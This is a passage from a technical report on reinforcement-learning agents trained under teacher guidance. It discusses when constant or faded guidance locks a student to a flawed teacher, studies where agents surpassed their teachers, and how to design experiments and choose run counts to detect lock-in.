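The teacher scored 43.4 per cent. A student under constant guidance scored less than two points higher than the teacher, and nine points lower than a student with no teacher. In two other teacher-student pairings, tested on a wider set of tasks, constant guidance also left each student's average within half a point of its teacher's. Fading the guidance did not always help. ATOD, a published method that fades it on a preset schedule, did worse than no teacher in two of the three pairings on the wider set.

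Another test supports copying as the explanation. Huang and colleagues took students at different stages of training and gave each 15 more updates, with or without a teacher. The teacher's benefit shrank as the student approached the teacher's level and became negative once the student was better. *RetireOPD* (2026) shows how this harm can arise within a single run. In a household task, the student took an action that led to success, but the teacher had assigned that action a very low probability, so the guidance discouraged it.

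The best schedule lowers the weight as the student's success rate approaches the teacher's, and permanently ends the guidance once the two are equal. For the delivery robot, the target would be the operator's 6.48 rather than 8.10, so the guidance would end as soon as the robot mastered the familiar route.

The exact ranking of schedules is uncertain, because each figure comes from one trained model, tested three times. On the science tasks, fading the guidance over 20, 40 and 60 updates gave success rates of 47, 30 and 45 per cent. There is no obvious reason for the middle schedule to be that much worse, so chance may explain much of the difference. The gap between constant guidance and no guidance is more convincing, because students with constant guidance finished close to their teachers in all three pairings.

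A designer can also let the agent copy its teacher only where the teacher is reliable. SiLRI, a robot-training method, makes this choice state by state, but *BEE* (2026) points out that it sets a single limit for the whole action. SiLRI therefore cannot, for example, follow an operator's steering closely while giving the robot more freedom over its speed.

### Agents that outperform their teachers

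Agents in many experiments end up better than the teachers that guided them, so lock-in is not inevitable. The broadest evidence comes from *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested deliberately imperfect teachers on 34 simulated tasks, with five runs per task. The teacher and the agent take turns controlling blocks of 100 steps. The teacher's share of the blocks rises if its blocks earn more reward than the agent's, and falls otherwise. The agent also learns to imitate the teacher's actions from the blocks the teacher controls.

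The method applies a small penalty for using the teacher, so the teacher's share of control falls even when the agent performs equally well. Without the penalty, the teacher still had partial control at the end of training on 13 of 25 tasks, which limited performance to the teacher's level. With it, the agents averaged 95.8 per cent of the best score any method achieved on each task. Agents whose guidance faded linearly averaged between 82 and 86 per cent, and unguided agents averaged 67 per cent.

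Outperforming the teacher is weaker evidence than it sounds for most of these tasks. Many of the teachers were agents that the researchers had trained with the same kind of algorithm and stopped early, and the algorithm could evidently do better with more training. The results may not apply to a human operator who has a mistaken belief about the new route.

Two further tests come closer to that case. In one, the agent had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The teacher planned the shortest path and ignored the slipping, so it never reached the other side. The agent kept the general route but learned to stay away from the holes, and succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time. Other methods with the same teacher succeeded at most 28 per cent of the time, and an unguided agent never left the start. In the other test, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, and Affinita and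 colleagues gave the teacher increasingly inaccurate weights for the cart and pole. The agent's final performance was about the same at every level of error except the largest, and even there it did better than an unguided agent.

A teacher can also help a student that is already slightly better overall. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a language model solved 195 of 688 software-repair tasks before training, while its teacher solved 192. After training on problems where the teacher had done better, the student solved 208. The gain of 13 tasks is small, and it is unclear how much of it would reappear in a repeat of the training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) also found that advice from a language model sped up learning even after they had degraded it.

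Together, these studies give good evidence that an agent can surpass a flawed teacher if its training withdraws the guidance and continues to reward results. They give much less evidence about human teachers, because all the teachers were programs, which do not get tired or change their standards. Even the driving agent that Wu and colleagues trained outperformed a model of a human driver, not a person. Most of the studies also introduce a method designed to end the agent's reliance on its teacher, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary schemes fail.

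### Running the tests

A designer needs at least four groups of agents to test for lock-in. One trains with no guidance, one with a constant guidance weight, one with the planned fade, and one with the planned fade and a deliberately bad teacher. Every group should get the same number of steps in the environment and the same amount of tuning. If the teacher also needs training, the designer should count the computing time that takes. Huang and colleagues did so in one comparison, and their guided agents still led the unguided ones by 13 to 18 percentage points for the same total computing time.

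The designer then scores all the agents on task reward alone, with exploration off and no operator. The first three groups can differ in several ways:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Faded guidance ends level with no guidance but gets there sooner | Guidance saved time and did no lasting harm |
| Faded guidance ends below no guidance | The guidance, or its removal, did lasting harm |
| Constant guidance ends below faded guidance | The extra reward or the copying was holding the agent down, and the fade released it |
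| Constant guidance ends above faded guidance | The agent still needed the guidance, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, or the guidance has corrected a flaw in the training process |
| All three end at the same level | Nothing yet, because all three may be stuck |

An unguided agent is a weak baseline on a hard task. On the frozen lake, a guided agent could have beaten an unguided one and still been far from the best policy. If possible, the designer should also compare the agents with a policy known to be good, such as one from a much longer training run.

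If the faded agents perform worse than the unguided ones, the designer can find the cause by training several copies of a faded agent further at zero guidance weight. One copy keeps its current exploration rate. If its task return rises to the level of the unguided agents, the fade ended too late or the critic still contained old bonuses. A second copy returns to a high exploration rate. If only this copy improves, the agent lacked data on the better behaviour. Some unguided agents should get the same extra exploration, because it might help any agent.

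To test whether the network itself is the problem, the designer can repeat Nikishin and colleagues' experiment. An agent with fresh networks gets the old replay buffer, with the guidance removed from its rewards, and a second fresh agent starts with an empty buffer. If the agent with the old buffer soon overtakes both the original agent and the second fresh agent, the data were good and the old network could not use them. If training includes a cloning loss, the designer should also continue training a copy of the original agent without that loss. If task return rises only for that copy, the cloning loss is probably what locked the agent in.

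If none of the copies improves, the agent may still lack data. A designer who knows a better way to do the task can check this by adding a few recorded examples of it to the replay buffer. For the delivery robot, these would be complete trips down the new route. If the agent then switches routes, it had not explored enough. If it stays on the familiar route, the problem is more likely to be in the network or the learning algorithm.

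The bad teacher should be consistently wrong, like the operator who always turns back on the new route. Random mistakes partly cancel out, so they make an easier test. Bad advice can also look sensible. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents learned a simple version of the Atari game Kangaroo almost perfectly on their own, but did much worse with the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". Uncertain advice is a milder test. In the frozen-lake experiments by Dagenais and David, only one of twenty combinations of adviser, amount of advice and uncertainty did worse than no advice.

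If agents with the good and the bad teacher reach the same final task return, and the bad teacher only slows them down, then fading out the guidance is enough for agents to recover from that kind of mistake. If worse teachers lead to lower final returns, some of the guidance still affects the agent after its weight has faded. The designer should repeat this test after changing the speed of the fade because, as Bahrpeyma notes, researchers do not yet know how the speed of a reward change affects the stability of learning.

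The number of training runs matters because lock-in may affect only some of them. If it happens in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing averages can take even more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

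$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.35, like the spread in Huang and Ontañón's hardest task, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 49 runs per group. They had ten.

The designer should also look at each run separately. If the delivery robot's average task return is 7.29, the robot may have learned the new route in half the runs and stayed on the familiar one in the other half, in which case no single run would have a return near the average.
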